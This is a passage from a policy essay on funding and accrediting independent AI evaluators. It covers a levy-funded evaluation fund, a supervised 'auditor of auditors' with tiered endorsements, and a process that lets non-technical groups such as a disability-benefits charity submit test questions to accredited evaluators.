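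A levy also leaves evaluators open to some pressure. Labs could lobby to shrink it, and a hostile government could refuse to pass the money on. Writing the formula into law and giving the fund a year's reserve would help, though neither would stop a determined legislature. A levy would also need to come with conflict-of-interest rules, because it doesn't address friendships or job offers between labs and evaluators.

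### An auditor of auditors

Someone also has to decide who qualifies for the fund's money. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accountants. The government would have the final say over its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Government approval would slow the body down, but American courts are more willing to accept a private body with public powers when officials supervise it.

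Withdrawing accreditation is a weak threat if the country can't do without the evaluator. The proposal's accreditation scheme has several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, which allows smaller punishments. An evaluator that mishandled a biology test could lose its biology endorsement and keep evaluating AI agents. The overseer could also order extra repeat checks at the evaluator's expense.

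The overseer will need to hire technical staff from the same small pool of people as the evaluators and the labs, so it should recruit some of its leaders from other fields. A former aviation inspector doesn't need to know how to fine-tune a model to tell whether an evaluation team kept proper records, asked for missing files and resisted pressure over its wording. California has until 2028 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, and it could use them to test some of these ideas before Congress acts.

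### What groups without technical staff need

A public-interest group can know something useful about AI without employing engineers. Suppose a charity advises people on disability benefits, and its clients report that a popular chatbot keeps wrongly telling them they don't qualify. The charity knows what claimants ask and what the right answers are, which METR's staff probably don't. It has no use for the model's weights and no secure room for reading a lab's incident logs.

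Giving confidential files to a group that can't protect or interpret them would mainly increase the chance of a leak. It would also give labs a good argument against sharing the files with anyone. Some people would still give the charity the same rights as METR, because they think technical tests for membership shut out the people who live with the harm. Their concern is fair, since evaluators will tend to ask about catastrophes if only organisations that specialise in catastrophic risk qualify.

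The better solution is to attach each right to the abilities it requires. Testing a public product in good faith and publishing the results needs no clearance, so the charity should have the same protection from retaliation as METR. Any organisation that asks for confidential records or unreleased models needs the skill and security to handle them. A civil society group that hires engineers could apply for accreditation, or join a consortium with an accredited evaluator, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues suggest for filling gaps in expertise.

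Everyone else should have a right to ask the evaluators questions. The charity might ask whether the chatbot misleads claimants more often when they write in poor English. An accredited evaluator would have to run the test within, say, 60 days or publish its reason for refusing. The evaluator could send 2,000 queries to the current version and the next one, and the charity would mark the answers. If the next version did worse, the charity could use the results in a comment that the lab had to answer, or in a petition to the regulator.

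Under the illustrative levy, the fund pays for 20 such questions a year. The overseer would need a fair way to choose them, perhaps reserving half the places for groups that have never had a question accepted. Otherwise, a few well-organised charities could take most of the places, and labs could try to fill the queue with harmless questions from groups they fund.
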